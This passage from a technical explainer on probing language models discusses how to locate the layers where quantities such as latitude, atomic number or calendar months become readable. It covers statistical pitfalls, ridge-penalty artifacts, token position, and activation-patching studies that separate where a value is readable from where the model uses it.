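Suppose a second quantity scores 0.710, 0.900, 0.899, 0.897 and 0.895 at the same layers, so that it peaks at layer 12. Someone who compared only the peaks would conclude that the model represents it eight layers before the first quantity, although the profiles rise together and both have their onset at layer 12.

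Onset also has weaknesses. Raising the threshold from 95% to 99% moves the first quantity's onset to layer 16. With scores for only every fourth layer, the true 95% onset could be anywhere from layer 9 to layer 12. And a small gain in R² can matter, because the typical error, the square root of 1 − R², falls by about 14% between layers 12 and 20. It is therefore best to publish the whole profile and to state the threshold with any onset.

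Chance also affects which layer comes out on top. For roughly normal data and n test examples, the standard error of R² is about

2√R² (1 − R²) / √n

At the peak of the first profile, the standard error is 0.17/√n, where n is the number of test examples. If the quantity were age and a fifth of the 99 sentences were used for testing, n would be 20 and the standard error 0.04, over six times the gap between layers 16 and 20. With a fifth of the 39,585 places in the world dataset, it would be 0.002, as large as the gap between layers 20 and 24. Comparisons between layers are somewhat more precise than this suggests, because every layer is tested on the same examples and a hard example tends to be hard at every layer. Repeating the procedure on random resamples of the data would show how often each layer scores highest.

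### What else moves a peak

The layer where a quantity becomes readable can depend more on the token probed than on the quantity. In "They are 70 years old.", a probe can identify the number at the token "70" before the first layer, but at the full stop it can do so only after attention has moved the value there. In GPT-J, the heads that carry numbers to the end of an addition problem are mostly in layers 9 to 14 of 28. The same age in the same run could therefore have its onset at the start of the model at one token and a third of the way through at another. Averaging over all tokens, as in the temperature study, mixes these profiles.

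Names that span several tokens add a further delay. The last token of "Chiang Mai", for example, may be a fragment that also occurs in many unrelated words. The early layers have to combine the pieces before the model can retrieve anything about the city, a step researchers call detokenization. A single-token name doesn't need this step, and its starting vector may already hold some geographical information, as ordinary word vectors do. Datasets with many multi-token names should therefore have later onsets. Plotting separate profiles for names of one, two, and three or more tokens would test this.

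A ridge probe's penalty can make R² rise with depth even when every layer holds the same information. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so activations usually get longer with depth. Suppose a quantity lies along one direction without any noise, and the sum of squares along that direction, s², is 1 at an early layer and 100 at a late one. Ridge regression keeps a fraction s²/(s² + λ) of the weight. With λ = 10 at both layers, that fraction is 9% at the early layer and 91% at the late one, which gives R² values of 0.17 and 0.99. Choosing λ separately at each layer, as Gurnee and Tegmark did, avoids most of this problem.

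Small samples can also affect where a probe peaks. When there are fewer examples than coordinates, a probe has trouble finding a quantity that varies little compared with everything else in the activation. The probe then tends to peak at the layer where the quantity is most prominent, and more data might reveal the quantity in an earlier layer. This may have affected the probes for computed positions, which had small training sets.

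How the data are split can also affect where a quantity seems to appear. Lei and Cooper used 11 wordings for each of 50 elements and tested their probes with five-fold cross-validation, but they don't mention keeping all the wordings for an element in the same fold. If they didn't, a probe could score well at any layer that encodes which element is named, even before the model has retrieved that element's properties, and the onset would look too early. The same objection applies to any profile whose training and test sets share values. The control tasks described earlier can measure how serious the problem is. In ELMo, for instance, the most accurate layer wasn't the most selective one.

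The residual stream keeps information by default, so once a layer has written a place's location at the last token of its name, the location should stay readable there in later layers. We should therefore expect a long plateau across layers, with tiny differences determining which layer is the peak.

### Where the model writes a value

Because an activation is a running sum, a probe's reading can be divided among the layers that contributed to it. For a probe with weights w and constant b, fitted at layer 20, the reading is

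b + w·(starting vector) + w·(what layer 1 added) + … + w·(what layer 20 added)

Suppose such a probe gives Lyon a latitude of 46 degrees. The constant might supply 30 degrees, the starting vector 1, layers 1 to 8 5, layers 9 to 12 8, and layers 13 to 20 the last 2. The profile peaks at layer 20, but layers 9 to 12 supply half of the 16 degrees added to the constant.

This breakdown is exact, but it doesn't show where the model computed the latitude. A layer may have copied the value from another token, or changed the value's format so that this probe could read it. Gurnee and colleagues could say more about the character count in Haiku because they examined both the inputs and the outputs of individual attention heads.

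A linear probe may also read a value many layers before the model can turn it into the right word. Lei and Cooper applied Llama 3 8B's final step, which scores every token in the vocabulary, to the activations at each layer. Linear probes could read atomic numbers well in the middle of the model, but for the prompt "The atomic number of Mg is", the correct answer, 12, entered the 50 highest-scoring tokens only in much later layers.

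### Changing one layer at a time

Researchers need several measurements at every layer to separate reading, writing and use. For a temperature sentence that ends in ", which is", they could take the following measurements.

| Measurement | What it locates |
|---|---|
| Fit a probe to the activation | where the temperature is easiest to read |
| Find what each layer adds to the probe's reading | where the temperature reaches this token in a readable form |
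| From a given layer on, stop the last token from attending to the number and the words after it | by which layer the last token has received what it needs |
| Change only the temperature at one token | how long later computation still depends on it there |

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, made changes of this kind at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Their prompts were calendar sums such as "Four months from March is". To change March into May, they added the difference between the two months' average activations at that layer to the activation at "March". In a second version, they changed the activation at the last token instead, using the difference between the averages for two answers, such as July and September.

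They measured the effect by the change in the model's preference between the old answer and the new one:

(new − old, after the change) − (new − old, before the change)

Here "new" and "old" are the model's scores for the two answers. If July scores 12 and September scores 7 before the change, and July scores 8 and September scores 11 after it, the effect is (11 − 8) − (7 − 12) = 3 − (−5) = 8.

Changing the starting month or the interval, such as "Four", had most of its effect in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, while changing the last token had most of its effect in the last third. By about layer 21 of 32 in Llama, the end of the prompt apparently already contains the necessary information from the earlier tokens. A probe could probably still read "March" at its own token after that, since nothing has to erase it, but the model no longer relies on it there.

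Release dates show the same gap in Llama 2 7B between where a quantity can be read and where the model uses it. Steering at the title stopped working by layer 20, so if the profile for release dates peaked at layer 24, the date would be easy to read at that layer, but changing it there would have no effect.

At the first layers, replacing the average activation for March with that for May is almost the same as replacing the word, so it changes the answer even if no layer has yet computed where March lies in the year. To find out by which layer the model has computed a quantity, a researcher would have to change that quantity without changing the rest of the word's meaning, for example by moving a city's activation only along the directions for latitude.

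Lei and Cooper came closer to this with the elements. They left out one element, fitted a spiral to Llama 3.1 70B's activations for the others, and replaced the last token's activation with the spiral's prediction for the missing element. At layer 20 of 80, 72% of the resulting atomic numbers were within 2 of the correct value, compared with 10% when they shuffled the atomic numbers along a straight line. The error fell over the early layers, levelled off by layer 20 and rose steeply after layer 30, where the model began to answer with words instead of numbers.

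Probes could read the atomic number up to the last layer, so that rise doesn't mean the information had gone. Lei and Cooper suggest that the activations at the other tokens had already determined the model's output by then, or that the later layers were doing other tasks. Their method may also have contributed, because they replaced the whole activation, which can destroy other information that the later layers need. Haim and McNamee instead added a difference and kept the rest. This could be why late changes to the last token worked for them but not for Lei and Cooper, although the prompts and model sizes also differ.

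For computed positions, An and colleagues replaced activations in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with ones from problems that had a different outcome. This shifted the model's answers most at layers 14 to 18 and hardly at all in the final layers. Their table of probe results puts the peak for the same type of problem at layer 20, which would mean that the position is easiest to read slightly after the layers where replacing activations has the most effect. But their text reports a peak R² of about 0.25 around layer 16, in the middle of those layers. Whether probing and replacement peak at different layers depends on which published number is correct.
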